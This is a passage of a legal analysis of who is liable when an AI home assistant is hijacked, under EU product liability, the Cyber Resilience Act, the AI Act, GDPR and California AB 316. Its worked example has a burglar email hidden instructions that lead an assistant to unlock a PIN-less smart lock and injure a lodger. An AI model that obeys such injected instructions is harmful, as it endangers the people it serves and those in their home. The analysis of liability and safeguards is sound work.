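A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions, its foreseeable use, its ability to learn, and the effect of other products likely to be used with it, for example in a smart home. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration.

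Documentation gives a commercial supplier only limited protection from liability. The European Parliament and Council state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and they forbid contracts that limit liability towards the injured person. A supplier therefore could not rely only on a security guide that tells owners to turn on approval before connecting a lock. The guide would still matter, because courts also consider how the manufacturer presented the product.

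A product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market, so a claimant must prove more than that a rival agent asks before unlocking doors. A supplier can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence looks weak for prompt injection because engineers have known about the problem for years, and the defence does not cover known defects that nobody could fix.

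Courts can help a claimant prove a defect by ordering a company to disclose relevant records and presuming a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if proving one is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Germany extends disclosure orders to third parties such as software suppliers, though A&O Shearman notes that a third party's refusal does not trigger the presumption. Defendants can request records too, so the transcripts and settings on the household's computer may become evidence.

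### Secure defaults become a legal duty

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for digital products that companies supply in the EU. Manufacturers will have to ship products in a secure default configuration if their risk assessment shows that this requirement is relevant. They can agree otherwise only with a business customer who orders a tailor-made product. The Act therefore requires some of what CISA's secure-by-design guidance only recommends.

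The Act lists smart door locks and general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes as important products, which face stricter checks before sale. Regulators have not yet shown how they will treat a general agent that reads email and also controls a lock.

Open-source projects have much lighter duties. Under the Act, open-source stewards are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. They will have to have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with authorities, but they do not have to ship secure defaults, and authorities cannot fine them. Volunteers who only contribute code have no duties under the Act.

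From December 2027, the secure-default requirement could also make it easier to get compensation. Under the liability directive, courts presume a product is defective if it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. An assistant sold with an unprotected door command might meet that condition.

### What the companies in the chain owe one another

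The EU's AI Act fines companies that breach it but does not itself compensate victims. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's existing definitions cover agents, but describes the Commission's thinking as preliminary. An agent built on another company's general-purpose model involves two regulated objects, the model and the system, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). These may have different providers, and the model's provider must document the model's capabilities and limits for companies that build on it.

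A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A household user therefore has none of a deployer's duties.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and the household assistant probably isn't one. Its intended purpose is not on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, excludes from this category AI used solely for convenience or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An assistant that controls a front door could fall under that exception. Even then, it is high-risk only if the product needs an outside health or safety assessment.

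Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises them, human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems, so a supplier can't avoid that classification by adding an approval prompt. Under the guidelines, an agent made of several systems is also assessed as a whole.

The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that this is meant to let the provider comply fully with the Act. Publishers of open-source tools and components other than general-purpose models are exempt.

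A company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. Specifying this removes the duty to cooperate but not any liability to a victim.

### Friends' letters and the household exemption

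The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to individuals who handle data in a purely personal or household activity. A person whose assistant reads a friend's letter at home is probably exempt, although the EU's Court of Justice has not ruled on agents. The court interprets the exemption narrowly, and in 2014 it held that the exemption did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. It would also not cover an assistant that handles the user's freelance work or publishes relatives' news on an open website.

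The exemption does not cover companies that provide the means of processing. A model provider that keeps messages for its own purposes, such as training, is a controller, meaning it decides why and how to use the data and has to answer for that use. The provider's position is less clear when it only produces the assistant's replies, because under the GDPR a processor normally works on a controller's instructions, and here the person giving the instructions has no GDPR duties.

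Under the GDPR, developers who publish a framework and receive no data from its users are normally neither controllers nor processors. The regulation requires controllers to protect data by design and by default, but only encourages software producers to help them. The UK's data protection regulator, which applies a very similar law, wrote in January 2026 that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop or deploy.

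The sister whose operation the assistant mentioned to a cousin could therefore ask a company that stores the message to give her access to her data or delete it, and could claim compensation if that company broke the GDPR. If the household exemption applies, she has no GDPR claim against the sibling who runs the assistant, and the framework's developers hold none of her data to delete.

### California and the autonomy defence

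Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, added by AB 316, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The section has no exception for open-source developers or private users, so it could apply to volunteers who develop an agent framework and to the owner of a home assistant.

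AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not by itself make anyone liable. The claimant still needs a legal ground, such as the general duty of ordinary care, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* sets out as existing law. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame somebody else. For example, a company whose agent unlocked a door could argue that the owner had removed the PIN.

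A framework's documentation could help or hurt its publisher's legal position. A clear warning about connecting an agent to door locks helps show that the owner took a known risk. But a publisher that warns about prompt injection will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen an attack.

California also has strict liability for defective products, but the state's Supreme Court has not decided whether an AI agent is a product. There is no binding federal standard for agents. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for evidence on securing AI agents. NIST guidance is generally voluntary, but a court may consult it when deciding what ordinary care required.

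### A burglar and an unlocked door

Suppose a burglar emails a household assistant hidden instructions to open the front door at two in the morning. The assistant runs on a free framework that volunteers publish. The user installed the framework, subscribed to a commercial cloud model and connected a smart lock that accepts remote commands without a PIN. The framework does not require the user's confirmation before unlocking the door. The burglar takes a laptop, breaks a cabinet and injures a lodger.

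The EU version of this case is set in Germany, and both the model and the lock reached the market after 9 December 2026. The burglar is liable in either place, but the victims may never find that person.

| Party | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|
| User | Exempt from product liability, but the lodger may have a negligence claim | The lodger may have a negligence claim, and the user cannot blame the AI's autonomy |
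| Framework's volunteers | Outside product liability, and a negligence claim would be difficult | No open-source exception in AB 316, but the lodger must show that they owed a duty of care |
| Model provider | Possibly liable, if a court finds the model defective | Possibly liable for negligence, and perhaps for a defective product |
| Lock maker | Liable if the missing PIN makes the lock defective | Possibly liable for negligence or a defective product |

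In Germany, the lodger's injury and the broken cabinet are covered kinds of damage. Coverage of the laptop is less certain because the directive refers to damage to or destruction of property but does not mention theft, and no court can yet have applied the new text to a burglary.

The lock maker looks like the easiest company to sue, because a lock is meant to keep strangers out and its maker can foresee that people will connect it to assistants. The maker would be liable for the lock's missing PIN but not for the assistant being easy to trick, because under the directive a manufacturer does not take on responsibility for another product merely by making a connection possible.

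The model provider can point out that no model resists every prompt injection and that the user connected this one to a door lock without an approval step. The defence based on a finished product's design suits a model that a company builds into its own product, but it is unclear how it applies when a private person connects the model at home. A court would also have to decide what safety the public may expect from a general model whose maker did not know it controlled a lock.

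If the lock had come with a PIN and the user had switched it off, the lock might not be defective. If a court still found a defect, for instance because a single careless tap removed the PIN, it could reduce the user's compensation for the user's own fault. It could not reduce the lodger's compensation for that reason, because the lodger did not switch off the PIN and the directive does not allow reductions based on a third party's acts. The burglar's actions would not reduce the lock maker's liability either.

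A California court would ask whether the same settings reflected ordinary care. The defendants would probably argue that a burglar's crime breaks the chain of responsibility, but this is less convincing when the product is supposed to prevent burglary. A jury could divide fault among the user, the lock maker and the other parties.

Under German law, a company that sells the same framework as a finished assistant becomes the manufacturer and is legally responsible for the volunteers' code. The missing approval step may then be a defect in its product, and the buyer no longer has to prove that the fault lay in the lock or the model.

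### Which safeguards the rules favour

Under EU product liability law, the maker of a commercial agent has a weak defence if it relies on an optional safeguard that most buyers would foreseeably leave off. The Cyber Resilience Act will require secure defaults, but it does not explicitly require an agent to ask before unlocking a door. Neither law generally requires safeguards that the owner cannot remove.

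A company still has a reason to make some limits mandatory. A customer who disables a safeguard may lose compensation, but lodgers, visitors and children keep their claims. The company therefore has more reason to stop users from disabling safeguards for a front door than for newsletters. California's rules require ordinary care in choosing safeguards, so a default that suits a competent programmer may be hard to defend in a product for families.

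These incentives largely do not affect non-commercial frameworks, whose defaults reach many of the people who build assistants at home. If OpenClaw falls under the open-source exclusion, its developers can keep letting it run commands without approval and face no EU product liability for doing so.

Keeping control of software also exposes commercial suppliers to more liability. A manufacturer that can still update its software remains liable for defects that develop after release, and for a lack of necessary security updates. One that gives up this control can more easily argue that a defect arose after release. The liability directive does not itself require anybody to provide updates, but the Cyber Resilience Act will from December 2027, so a company that sells an assistant will find it harder to escape responsibility by abandoning it.
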